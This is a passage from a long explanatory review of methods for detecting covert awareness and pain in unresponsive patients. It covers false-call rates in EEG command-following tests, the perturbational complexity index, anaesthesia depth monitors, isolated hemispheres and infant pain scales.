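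The researchers began with EEGs recorded from 974 patients for ordinary clinical reasons. For each analysis, they applied its timetable of commands to a stretch of recording, as though someone had been speaking to the patient at those moments. No commands had been given, so any positive result was false. After settling all the rules, they repeated the test on 730 new patients from the same source, and they also applied the rules to 544 people in a coma about a day after cardiac arrest.

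Three of the ten had high false-call rates:

| Analysis | First clinical group | New patients | Coma after cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral test (2011) | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| Search for the best settings (2026) | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Touch-counting test (2018) | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

The cause was different each time.

Goldfine's own group published the spectral test two years before they criticised Cruse's statistics, and it contains a version of the same mistake. The test compares the strength of the EEG at each frequency between two conditions, such as imagery and rest. To estimate how much that strength varies by chance, it leaves out one piece of data at a time and recalculates. The pieces it left out were too small. Each command yielded several very similar estimates, so dropping one changed little, and the test underestimated the random variation, typically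 by a factor of about four.

This error doesn't restore the evidence that Cruse's three patients were following commands. The 2013 reanalysis used a very similar test on them and found no sign that they were, and a flaw that produces too many positives cannot easily explain a negative result.

The 2026 method, by du Bois and colleagues, tries many settings and time points and keeps the best. It compares the peak accuracy during a long task period with the peak during a short baseline. The highest of many random numbers tends to exceed the highest of a few, so the task period has an advantage even when there is nothing to find. In Gorenshtein's version, 38% of recordings of pure random noise passed. Du Bois's team use the rule to choose patients for training with a brain-computer interface, which is less serious than diagnosing awareness. They also report a separate check against shuffled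 labels. When Gorenshtein and colleagues required patients to pass that check too, the false-call rate fell from 22% to 2%.

In the touch-counting test, a patient feels vibrations at several places on the body and counts those at one of them. The software makes ten attempts to identify the right place, each with a one-in-eight chance of being correct by luck, and three correct attempts are enough for a positive result. If the attempts were independent, this would happen by luck about 12% of the time. The threshold is therefore lenient, and the actual false-call rate is close to this calculated rate.

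All three analyses also detect real responses. In recordings of 19 volunteers counting touches on one fingertip, the 2018 rule was positive in 36 of 38 sessions. A success rate like this does not measure how often a method would be positive without a response, although researchers often validate methods by showing that they work in healthy volunteers.

#### Repeated runs

Doctors are advised to test patients more than once, because a patient who is asleep or exhausted today may respond tomorrow. But each additional run raises the chance of a false positive. Under the published touch-counting rule, which allows two runs and requires only one to be positive, 24.5% of patients tested positive when given no command. Among 639 patients with enough recording for seven runs, the share with at least one positive result rose from 14% after the first run to 63% after the seventh.

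A stricter threshold for each run can compensate for repeated testing, but it may miss many true responses. Gorenshtein and colleagues set thresholds aiming for a 5% chance of at least one false positive over five runs. At those thresholds, a single run of the spectral test still detected 95% to 100% of genuine imagery sessions in volunteers and stroke patients. The touch-counting statistic detected at most 30%, and a statistic from the 2026 method at most 16%. The tasks differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

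#### A correction that worked

Gorenshtein and colleagues fixed the fault in the spectral test by leaving out all the data from one command at a time, instead of one small estimate. They chose this change before trying it on the new patients, where it cut the rate of false calls from 22.9% to 0.8%. Among patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.4%.

The correction reduced sensitivity only slightly. The test separated imagery from rest in 98% of stroke patients' sessions before the correction and 93% afterwards. A high false-call rate therefore sometimes comes from a fixable mistake rather than a trade-off with sensitivity.

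#### Analyses with few false calls

Claassen's classifier, which found responses in 16 of 104 intensive care patients, did fairly well. Gorenshtein and colleagues ran his team's published code and found false-call rates of 6.9% in the first clinical group and 3.4% in the second. At rates like those, the classifier would have flagged four to seven of his patients even if none had responded. A second recording of each patient would raise that number, but false calls would still be expected to produce well under 16.

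The method behind Cruse's disputed result had a false-call rate of about 2% in the new patients, lower than its critics might have predicted. That is four times the 0.5% its rule implies, but at 2% there would still be less than a 1% chance of three or more false calls among 16 patients. The comparison isn't decisive, because the recordings probably differed. Goldfine and colleagues had found strong, fluctuating muscle activity in Cruse's patients, and ordinary clinical recordings may contain less of it.

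*Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* describes the same kind of check for fMRI, which imposed imaginary task timetables on 1,465 scans of people at rest. In earlier work on nearly the same scans, alternating 30-second periods of activity and rest produced more false positives than any other timetable tried. The tennis test also uses 30-second periods. It requires activity in a region chosen beforehand, which should exclude many false positives, but the earlier result is still a reason to run this check on each centre's fMRI analysis too.

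#### False calls and clinical false positives

Gorenshtein and colleagues caution that their rates are not the rates at which doctors wrongly diagnose awareness. The patients in these recordings heard no commands, whereas a clinical false positive would be a positive result in a patient who heard the commands and did not follow them. That patient's brain might still react to the voice, so the clinical rate could be higher than the false-call rate. It could also be lower at a laboratory that cleans its recordings more thoroughly. Measuring the clinical rate would require playing commands to unaware patients, and nobody can identify such patients with certainty. Researchers can ask volunteers to listen to the commands and ignore them, but a volunteer's EEG may lack the artifacts that cause trouble in patients.

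For the same reason, the study does not show that any particular patient in the original research was a false positive.

The other limit is that Gorenshtein and colleagues had to rebuild most of the analyses from published descriptions, without the manufacturer's software for the touch-counting test and without asking the original researchers to check the result. Where a description left a choice open, they used the option that gave the fewest positives, which favours the methods. To see how much such choices matter, they also built the 2018 and 2026 analyses a second time, working only from the published texts. On the same recordings, the first version of the 2026 method called 26.5% positive and the second called 96% positive. Most of that gap came from how the data were divided between training and testing, a decision the publication does not mention. In the second version, even the check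 against shuffled labels did not reliably limit false positives.

This makes the exact percentages less reliable, and Gorenshtein and colleagues say that between one and four of the ten analyses would exceed 5% depending on how they are built. It is also a serious finding, because if two careful readings of the same paper produce rates of 96% and 26.5%, a doctor can learn very little from the name of a published method about how far to trust its result. Gorenshtein and colleagues want every positive result to be reported with the false-call rate of the exact rule that produced it, including the number of runs allowed, and with that rule's detection rate in people known to be responding.

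### What the errors do to the one-in-four figure

Misses and false calls distort the observed share of responders in opposite directions. If *s* is the test's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate, then

observed share = *s* × true share + *f* × (1 − true share)

because the positives consist of detected responders and wrongly flagged non-responders. Rearranging gives

true share = (observed share − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

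The table below applies this to the 25% of behaviourally unresponsive patients who responded in Bodien's study, using a sensitivity of 38% and four values of *f*. The sensitivity comes from the patients who could follow commands at the bedside.

| False-positive rate | Estimated true share | Positives that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 100% |
| 5% | 61% | 92% |
| 14% | 46% | 70% |
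| 23% | 13% | 20% |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of how many patients are aware. The 25% and the 38% come from different patients, tested with a mixture of fMRI and EEG. The 14% and 23% are false-call rates from reconstructed EEG analyses run on other people's recordings. They are used in place of clinical false-positive rates, which nobody has measured. The formula also assumes that silent patients who can follow commands are as easy to detect as patients who can move. If they were easier to detect, with a sensitivity of 70% (the lowest figure for healthy volunteers), the first row's estimate would fall from 66% to 36%.

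Even so, the example is useful because its results vary so widely. If one patient in four tests positive, the share of the group able to follow commands could be two-thirds or about one in eight. If the false-positive rate is around 5% or lower, misses outnumber false positives and the published figure is probably too low. If the rate is 23%, most of the positive results are wrong.

The higher rates have some bearing on Bodien's study. Some of its centres analysed EEG by comparing power spectra at each electrode, and Bodien and colleagues cite the 2011 spectral test among the methods the centres had tried on healthy people. They say their centres' procedures make spurious responses unlikely, and they treat a positive result as specific. The work of Gorenshtein and colleagues suggests that each centre should now check on its own recordings whether spurious responses are unlikely.

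### Recovery as an outside check

Researchers have also looked at what happened to silent patients after the test. If positive results were mostly noise, we would not expect them to predict recovery.

Positive results do predict recovery. Claassen's team followed up their intensive care patients, and Hawkins reports that those with a positive EEG had a more than fourfold advantage in reaching functional independence within a year, defined as managing without a carer for at least eight hours a day. In 2022, Egbebike, Claassen and others published a larger study, for which they screened 598 patients. According to Inside Precision Medicine's *Covert brain activity predicts recovery after acute brain injury*, a positive result predicted earlier recovery better than the patient's age or the extent or cause of the damage.

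This is good evidence that Claassen's test measures something real about the brain, but weaker evidence that it measures awareness. Producing a response takes working connections between the areas for hearing, language and movement, and a brain that still has them is probably more likely to heal, whatever the patient is experiencing at the time. A test could therefore predict recovery very well just by measuring how much of the brain had survived.

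Even false calls might predict recovery to some degree. The uncorrected spectral test made them in 23% of ordinary patients but only 11.5% of comatose ones, so some property of healthier EEG may make them more likely. Gorenshtein and colleagues say that a link with outcome does not validate a test of consciousness. The test result may also influence the outcome, because it can affect whether families and doctors continue life support.

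Recovery is also a poor guide to which individual results were wrong. Hawkins cites evidence that about 60% of patients with cognitive motor dissociation never regain even partial independence, and that 15% to 30% never regain consciousness as doctors judge it. Those patients might have been false positives, or they might have been aware on the day of the test and then died or stayed paralysed and silent. A patient with a negative result who wakes up a month later may have been aware all along, like Bardin's patient, or may have become aware after the test.

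*Covert Consciousness* treats the difficulty as part of the wider problem of judging the mental condition of someone whose behaviour no longer reflects their inner state in the usual way. Medical researchers normally validate a new test against an established one. Here the established test is the bedside examination, for which Wang and colleagues cite misdiagnosis rates approaching 40%, and which by definition detects no command following in patients with cognitive motor dissociation. More interviews with patients who recover would help, particularly if researchers asked about the day of the test before revealing the result. A clear memory of trying, or of hearing the voice and ignoring it, would be valuable evidence. Having no memory of the test would be inconclusive, because people can forget things they were aware of.

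## Measures of awareness that need no cooperation

Command-following tests depend on hearing, language, memory and persistence, and a brain injury can destroy any of these while leaving the patient aware. Aubinet and colleagues cite a study of fully conscious people with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension. The CRS-R, a bedside examination, wrongly classified half of them as minimally conscious.

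Aubinet and colleagues also compare minimally conscious patients who show some understanding of language with those who show none. Brain scans of the two groups differ in the language network but not in regions that researchers usually associate with consciousness, such as the thalamus. A patient's failure to obey commands may therefore reflect lost language rather than less awareness.

Some tests require no deliberate response. Researchers play sounds, read a story aloud or stimulate the brain directly, and measure the resulting brain activity. These tests can work in patients who cannot follow a command, but they lack the best reason for inferring awareness from a command-following test, which is that the patient responded deliberately. Without a deliberate response, the activity could occur without awareness, because brains process a great deal that people never experience.

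### A broken pattern of sounds

The local-global test, which Bekinschtein and colleagues devised, uses two kinds of irregularity in a series of tones.

1. The patient hears groups of five tones. In the version described in *Microdosing with psilocybin mushrooms*, a drug study, each tone lasts 50 milliseconds. The first four are identical, and the fifth either matches them or has a different pitch. A different fifth tone is a local deviation, because it breaks the pattern within its group.
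2. One kind of group makes up about 80% of a block, according to *Conscious processing of global and local auditory irregularities causes differentiated heartbeat-evoked responses*, and another kind makes up the rest. Each rare group is a global deviation, because it breaks the pattern of the block.
3. In some blocks most groups end in a different tone, so the rare group is five identical tones. Nothing within that group is irregular. It is only unusual in comparison with the groups before it.
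4. Researchers average the EEG over many groups. Healthy people show an early response to local deviations and a later, more widespread response to global ones, known as the global effect.

The early response is poor evidence of awareness because it can occur in patients with any of the diagnoses, including coma, according to *Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States*. The global effect is more interesting because it depends on a rule that extends over many seconds. It disappears in healthy people when a visual task distracts them, as *Prognostication after cardiac arrest* reports. *Pupil dilation response elicited by violations of auditory regularities* describes a version that measured volunteers' pupil size instead of their EEG. When volunteers simply listened, only those who had noticed the rule showed the effect.

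These findings also explain why the test misses so many aware patients. Someone who is bored, in pain or thinking about something else may never notice the rule. The original researchers asked people to count the rare groups, which helps them notice the rule but makes the test depend on instructions again.

It is less clear whether the global effect can occur without awareness. Bekinschtein's group reported that nearly all patients who showed it were conscious, but Tzovara and colleagues found it in 10 of 24 patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest, some of them sedated. *Prognostication after cardiac arrest* suggests that earlier testing, different sounds and a different analysis may explain the disagreement. If all 24 were unaware, the false-positive rate was 42%. Habituation could produce such false positives, because the brain responds less and less to a repeated sequence and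 more strongly to a new one, even if the person notices neither. *Illuminating consciousness* mentions similar doubts about the P300, a brain wave that follows unexpected events and has also appeared in comatose patients.

### Following the meaning of a story

Tests that use beeps are dull, and a patient who stops listening will fail them. Alkhoury, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG*, used children's audiobooks instead. Their two patients, aged 16 and 21 when they heard the stories, had suffered severe brain injuries as children, and both appeared vegetative on the CRS-R.

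1. The team recorded EEG while one patient heard nearly six minutes of Dr. Seuss and the other about 14 minutes of a *Judy Moody* book.
2. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how probable each word was, given the words before it. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a one-in-two chance scores 1, and a word with a one-in-1,000 chance scores about 10.
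3. They used regression to estimate how the EEG changes in the moments after a word, depending on its surprisal. In healthy listeners, surprising words produce a dip in voltage at the back of the head about 400 milliseconds later.
4. They measured how well this estimate predicted stretches of EEG that they had not used to make it. They then shuffled the surprisal values among the words 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. If the patient's brain had responded to surprisal, the true values should predict the EEG better than nearly all the shuffled ones.

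Both patients showed the effect, with p-values of 0.0175 and 0.0035, and the dips came at 388 and 440 milliseconds. Both had responded to movement commands in earlier EEG tests, so the result agrees with other evidence that they were aware. But two successes cannot establish a test's sensitivity, and the team tested nobody known to be unaware.

The result might not require understanding. Surprising words tend to be longer and less common, and shuffling the surprise values breaks their connection with word length as well as with meaning, so a brain that reacted only to long words might pass the test. However, Alkhoury and colleagues cite earlier work in which the response in healthy listeners depended heavily on whether they understood what they heard.

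Even if the brain processed the meaning, it might have done so automatically, as critics suggested of Owen's tennis test. This is less likely with a story than with a single word, because listeners have to combine words to know which one would be surprising. Nobody knows how much of that combining the brain can do without awareness.

The story test doesn't require patients to remember instructions and keep following them, but they still have to hear and understand language. Like tests that use commands, it would miss an aware patient with global aphasia.

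### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) requires neither hearing nor language. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the brain's response is. The index is based on theories that a conscious brain must be both integrated, so that its areas affect one another, and differentiated, so that they don't all do the same thing. In deep sleep, the response either stays near the stimulated area or spreads as a uniform wave. In an awake brain, it travels through many areas, which respond differently and at different times.

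Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced the calculation.

1. Deliver the pulse. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic field, which induces a current in the cortex below. This is transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, give the field strength as 1 to 3 tesla.
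2. Record the EEG. Casali's team used 60 electrodes and analysed the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. They repeated the pulse roughly 200 times and averaged the recordings, so that activity unrelated to it largely cancelled out.
3. Make a binary matrix. Software estimates where in the cortex the signals came from and tests whether the activity at each place and moment is statistically significant. Each row of the matrix stands for a place and each column for a moment. A cell contains 1 if the activity there was significant and 0 if not.
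4. Compress the matrix. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods that shrink computer files, counts the different patterns needed to describe it.
5. Normalise the count, to allow for the size of the matrix and the share of cells that are active.

The formula is

PCI = *c* × log₂*L* ÷ (*L* × *H*)

where *c* is the number of patterns and *L* the number of cells. *H* is the entropy of the matrix:

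*H* = −*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of cells that contain 1. Entropy is 1 when half the cells are active and about 0.47 when a tenth are. Dividing by it matters because a matrix that is nearly all zeros compresses well, however the few ones are arranged.

Each of the invented matrices below covers four places and four moments and has eight active cells. Counting the patterns means joining the rows into one string and cutting it into pieces. Each piece continues as long as it matches a stretch that began earlier in the string, and ends with the first digit that breaks the match.

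| | Repetitive | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 0110 | 0110 |
| Place 2 | 0110 | 1000 |
| Place 3 | 0110 | 1110 |
| Place 4 | 0110 | 0101 |
| Pieces | 0 / 1 / 10 / 011001100110 | 0 / 1 / 10 / 100 / 0111 / 0010 / 1 |
| Number of patterns (*c*) | 4 | 7 |

In the repetitive matrix, every row after the first is a copy, so a single piece covers them all. New patterns keep appearing in the varied matrix, so it takes more pieces to cover.

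The normalisation works properly only for much larger matrices. With 1,000 rows of 0110, *c* would still be 4, and PCI would be 4 × 11.97 ÷ 4,000, or about 0.01. A matrix of the same size with no regularities would need about 334 patterns, giving a PCI of about 1.

Real brains score in between. One of Casali's volunteers scored 0.51 while awake, and 0.21 and 0.23 in two recordings from deep sleep. During sleep, the weaker pulse produced a brief local response, while a stronger one activated much of the cortex, but so uniformly that the matrix still compressed well.

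Random noise has no regularities either, so it would score very high if it got into the matrix. The averaging and the significance test are meant to exclude it, leaving activity that the pulse caused. Other researchers measure complexity without a pulse, which is easier but loses this protection against noise. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) applied Lempel-Ziv compression to ordinary EEG, and *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) is a more recent attempt to measure complexity without stimulation.

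#### Setting the threshold

Casali's team first calculated PCI in people whose state they knew, and then in 20 patients with brain injuries.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep or anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in (aware, able to move only the eyes) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
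| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

Three anaesthetics that act on the brain in different ways all lowered PCI to about the same level as deep sleep. One volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking, which suggests that PCI does not simply measure responsiveness. Scores from conscious and unconscious people did not overlap, but the lowest score from a minimally conscious patient was only 0.01 above the highest score from an unconscious person. With so few patients, the lack of overlap could have been partly luck.

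Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) set a formal cut-off in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They used a benchmark group of 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could communicate, all of whom could report whether they had been conscious, including in states such as dreaming, when they were unresponsive but having experiences. The team compared sensitivity with the false-positive rate at different cut-offs and found one that classified everyone in the group correctly.

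The perfect score came from the same people used to set the cut-off, so the results in new patients matter more. Among those patients, the cut-off detected 36 of 38 who were minimally conscious, or 94.7%. This is far higher than the 38% sensitivity of command-following tests, though those tests were done on different patients. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a study by an independent team, reported a similar result, with 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients scoring above the cut-off.

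PCI also seems to work where ordinary EEG is misleading. Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues found high PCI values in all their minimally conscious patients, including some with the slow EEG that doctors associate with unconsciousness (*Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*).

#### High scores in vegetative patients

Nine of the 43 vegetative patients in the 2016 study scored above the cut-off, as did four of 11 in the independent study. They may have been aware without showing it, or the test may have been wrong, and nobody could settle it by asking them. About one in five of Bodien's patients in a coma or vegetative state responded to commands, which is close to nine in 43, but the two tests might not pick out the same people. Casali recommended trying PCI on vegetative patients who respond to commands in a scanner. High scores in those patients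 would support both tests.

The perfect specificity in the benchmark group also depends on memory, because someone who reports no experience after anaesthesia may have had one and forgotten it. The independent team also took each patient's highest score from several stimulation sites. As with repeated command tests, this raises the chance of a false positive unless researchers also use highest scores to set the cut-off.

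A pulse over dead or badly damaged cortex can cause a false negative because it may produce no response at all, so researchers use brain scans to avoid such areas. Without a significant response, the index is unreliable, and a low value is not evidence that the patient is unaware.

Researchers usually describe a high PCI as evidence of a capacity for consciousness. PCI does not distinguish pleasure from pain, so it cannot detect distress, although it might identify patients who could be in distress. Builders could apply an equivalent pulse to an emulation, but a cut-off derived from human brains might not be valid there.

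### Anaesthesia monitors and the isolated forearm

During many operations, anaesthetists give one drug to make the patient unconscious and another to paralyse the muscles. If the anaesthetic is too weak, the patient may wake up unable to move or speak. The anaesthetist can leave one forearm unparalysed, which allows a fairly direct check for awareness that is not possible with most brain injuries.

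In the isolated forearm technique, as *General Anesthesia* describes it, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm before injecting the muscle relaxant, so that the drug cannot reach the forearm. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze their hand. About 5% of patients do so just after the anaesthetist inserts the breathing tube, and the rate is higher in younger patients. The researchers who reported the 5% considered it conservative.

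Few patients remember anything like this. *Awareness During Anaesthesia* describes a trial in 2,500 patients at high risk of waking during surgery. Of those who had routine care, 0.91% later recalled being awake. The comparison with 5% is rough because the patients and the moments tested were different, but it suggests that many people respond during anaesthesia and then forget.

#### What the monitors measure

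Many anaesthetists use a monitor that turns EEG from the forehead into a single number. The best known calculates the bispectral index (BIS), which runs from 100 in a fully awake person to 0 when the brain has no electrical activity. *Hybrid Intelligent System to Perform Fault Detection on BIS Sensor During Surgeries* gives 40 to 60 as the range for general anaesthesia.

The manufacturer keeps the full formula secret, but one known component is the ratio of EEG power at 30 to 47 Hz to power at 11 to 20 Hz (Kreuzer, 2017, *EEG Based Monitoring of General Anesthesia*). Forehead muscles also produce electrical activity in the higher band, so tense muscles can raise the reading, and paralysing them can lower it without any change in the brain.

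In 2015, Peter Schuller and colleagues gave muscle relaxants, but no anaesthetic, to ten volunteers. They stayed fully awake while paralysed, yet their BIS fell below 60, into the range taken to indicate unconsciousness during surgery. The British anaesthetist Ian Russell compared monitors with the isolated forearm technique in surgical patients, and found that some squeezed on request while the monitor indicated adequate anaesthesia.

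*Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* reports that propofol, dexmedetomidine and ketamine can produce quite different EEGs at a similar depth of sedation. Casali cites evidence that the BIS also cannot reliably distinguish conscious from unconscious patients after brain injury.

The monitors can still be useful. In the trial of 2,500 high-risk patients, 0.17% of those with a BIS monitor recalled being awake, compared with 0.91% of those in routine care. Adjusting the dose to keep the monitor's reading low probably prevents some patients from waking, even though the reading can be wrong for an individual patient.

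The forearm technique can miss awareness. A clear squeeze on request is strong evidence that a low BIS reading was wrong, but a patient who does not squeeze might still be dreaming, or awake but confused, unable to hear the request or too drowsy to respond.

### Islands of awareness

In hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, surgeons disconnect a diseased part of the cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain. They leave the tissue in place with its blood supply, so it stays alive, but it receives no signals from the senses, except sometimes smell, and cannot move any part of the body. The other hemisphere keeps working, and the patient can usually lead a satisfying life. If the disconnected cortex had experiences of its own, researchers would call it an island of awareness.

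*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports EEG recordings from ten children before and after surgery. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large area at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Recordings made seven months to three years after the operation showed large slow waves over the disconnected cortex while the children were awake.

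The team measured this slowing with the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply EEG power falls as frequency rises. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics than in wakefulness. When compared with values from 44 healthy children, those from the connected cortex were typical of wakefulness, while those from the disconnected cortex were between the second and third (deepest) stages of non-REM sleep. Nine of the ten values from the disconnected cortex lay outside the entire range for awake children.

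The match with sleep was not exact. The disconnected cortex had no spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. Its slow waves were also smaller and longer than a sleeper's. Colombo and colleagues think the slowing comes mainly from losing input from deeper structures, which normally keep the cortex active. The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other side, but its activity did not slow significantly.

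They conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced, and they are right to call this provisional. In studies that repeatedly woke people from non-REM sleep, participants reported a dream after 12% to 45% of awakenings and no experience at all after only 22% to 50%. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are plainly conscious despite prominent slow waves. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small area with more wakeful activity.

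Brain scans add further mixed evidence. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere of people*, examined eight isolated hemispheres for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active during daydreaming and remembering. Activity in these regions still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people. The usual opposition between this network and other areas was weaker, which Bauer and colleagues take as a sign that any consciousness might be reduced. In a smaller scanning study, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, also inferred a lower level of consciousness.

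Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary for consciousness but not as proof of it. Colombo and colleagues point out that the network can persist in coma and under anaesthesia. They also note that psychedelic drugs can disrupt it while people have vivid experiences, which makes even its necessity doubtful. The scans therefore do little to weaken the EEG evidence, but neither can settle the question.

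Asking the patient does not help, because the hemisphere that controls speech has no access to whatever happens in the isolated one. An emulation of cortex without a simulated body or brainstem would be in much the same position as the isolated hemisphere.

Both teams suggest measuring PCI in the disconnected cortex. A low score would add to the evidence that it is unaware. A high score would be harder to interpret, because the cut-off comes from people with connected brains who could later say whether they had been conscious.

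## Reading pain from behaviour in infants and patients who cannot speak

The tests described so far can detect pain only if the patient can answer a question about it. At the bedside, doctors and nurses usually judge pain from behaviour, such as a grimace, a cry or a limb pulling away. Researchers have turned these signs into scoring systems for infants, people with dementia and patients with brain injuries. The early history of surgery on newborns shows how badly observers can misjudge pain without such systems, and why behaviour alone is not enough to judge it.

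### Surgery on newborns without pain relief

Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief. Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues (2017), in *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, cite a report on operations to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart. In 77% of cases, the baby received a muscle relaxant, either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic gas. Muscle relaxants prevent movement but do not relieve pain.

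Yuki and colleagues attribute the practice of operating on newborns without anaesthesia to a belief that they could not feel pain. According to *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, many doctors were more worried about the risks of opiates. Jeffrey Lawson, who was born prematurely, had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and died five months later. In *To know where we came from*, Andersen (2020) credits the campaign by Jeffrey's mother, Jill, and research by Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues with changing medical practice.

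Anand's best-known study, *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), involved 16 premature babies having surgery to close the ductus arteriosus. All received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The team measured stress hormones such as adrenaline, along with blood sugar and other markers of metabolism.

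The babies without fentanyl had much larger hormonal responses. On the second and third days after surgery, their urine also contained more of a substance that muscle releases as it breaks down. They had circulatory and metabolic complications and, according to Yuki and colleagues, needed more help with breathing. In another of Anand's trials, with 36 newborns, those given the anaesthetic halothane had lower peak stress hormone levels and fewer complications than those who were not.

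The relaxant had paralysed these babies, so they could not have shown pain in their behaviour. An observer would have seen still babies in both groups. The evidence came instead from their blood, urine and recovery.

The fentanyl trial did not prove that newborns feel pain. Hormones can respond to injury without any experience, and fentanyl might suppress that response directly. With only eight babies in each group, the difference in complications could also have been partly luck. But doctors could see that better anaesthesia probably helped the babies recover without settling whether newborns feel pain. *New techniques, new challenges* points out that doctors can still only extrapolate what a baby feels during a procedure from what older people report.

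### How a pain scale works

To build a pain scale, researchers choose signs that tend to appear when people are in pain, score each one and add up the scores. They divide the totals into bands or set a cut-off for treatment. The FLACC scale, for example, covers a child's face, legs, activity, cry and consolability (how easily someone can comfort the child). Each item scores 0 to 2, for a total of up to 10.

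The revised Premature Infant Pain Profile (PIPP-R) adds measurements from monitors and an allowance for babies who react weakly. A nurse might use it to assess pain during a heel prick, the usual way of taking a newborn's blood.

1. Before the prick, note the baby's age and whether the baby is awake or asleep. Average the heart rate and blood oxygen over 15 seconds.
2. Film the face for 30 seconds after the prick and keep recording heart rate and oxygen.
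3. Give 0 to 3 points for each of three facial expressions, depending on how long it lasts, and for the largest rise in heart rate and fall in oxygen.
4. If these five items add up to more than zero, add 0 to 3 points each for prematurity and for the baby's state beforehand.

Here is an invented case of a very premature baby.

| Item | Observation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Bulging brow | 14 of 30 seconds | 2 |
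| Eyes squeezed shut | 12 of 30 seconds | 2 |
| Furrow from nose to mouth | 8 of 30 seconds | 1 |
| Heart rate | Up by 17 beats a minute | 2 |
| Blood oxygen | Down by 4 percentage points | 1 |
| Subtotal | | 8 |
| Age, counted from the start of pregnancy | 27 weeks | 3 |
| State beforehand | Quietly asleep | 3 |
| Total | | 14 |

*Cultural Adaptation and Validation of the Premature Infant Pain Profile-Revised (PIPP-R)* classifies scores of 0 to 6 as no pain or mild pain, 7 to 12 as moderate and 13 to 21 as severe, so this baby's pain counts as severe. A full-term baby who was awake and active would get no extra points, so the same reaction would score 8, which is moderate.

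The extra points reflect a reasonable judgement that a weak reaction from a very premature baby may indicate as much pain as a strong one from an older baby. But they also make the score jump at the bottom of the scale. If the baby in the table had not reacted, the total would have been 0. A brief frown scoring one point would have raised it to 7, which counts as moderate pain. The scale needs a jump somewhere, because otherwise a very premature baby sleeping peacefully would score 6.

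### The Nociception Coma Scale-Revised

Caroline Schnakers and others at the University of Liège developed the Nociception Coma Scale for patients with disorders of consciousness. The revised version (NCS-R) has three subscales and a maximum score of 9.

| Points | Movement | Voice | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reaches towards the painful place | Intelligible words | Crying |
| 2 | Pulls the limb away | Other vocal sounds | Grimace |
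| 1 | Abnormal posture, such as rigid limbs | Groaning | Reflex mouth movement or startle |
| 0 | None, or limp | None | None |

Chatelle, Majerus and colleagues (2012), in *A sensitive scale to assess nociceptive pain*, tested the original version of the scale on 27 vegetative and 37 minimally conscious patients. They watched each patient at rest for a minute, tapped both shoulders, then pressed on each middle fingernail with a device that measured the force. They increased the pressure gradually and stopped as soon as the patient reacted.

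The average score was 0.9 at rest, 1.5 after the taps and 4.8 after the nail pressure. The original scale also had a visual subscale, for startling, moving the eyes or fixing the gaze. Chatelle and colleagues dropped it because patients did these things about as often after a tap as after the painful pressure. At a cut-off of 4 points, dropping it raised the scale's sensitivity from 46% to 73% and left its specificity at 97%.

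Sensitivity here means the share of nail presses that scored at or above the cut-off, and specificity means the share of shoulder taps that scored below it. Neither figure measures how accurately the scale detects felt pain. A cut-off of 3 detected 96% of nail presses in the vegetative patients, while a cut-off of 4 detected 83% in the minimally conscious patients. The scale therefore distinguished painful from harmless touch at least as well in the patients who many doctors believe feel no pain. A good measure of nociception would be expected to do this, so the result is little evidence of what they experience.

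Later studies arrived at different cut-offs. *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness* (Bonin, Lejeune and colleagues, 2023) reports that one study arrived at 2 points. A patient can score 2 just by pulling a hand away, which can be a spinal reflex.

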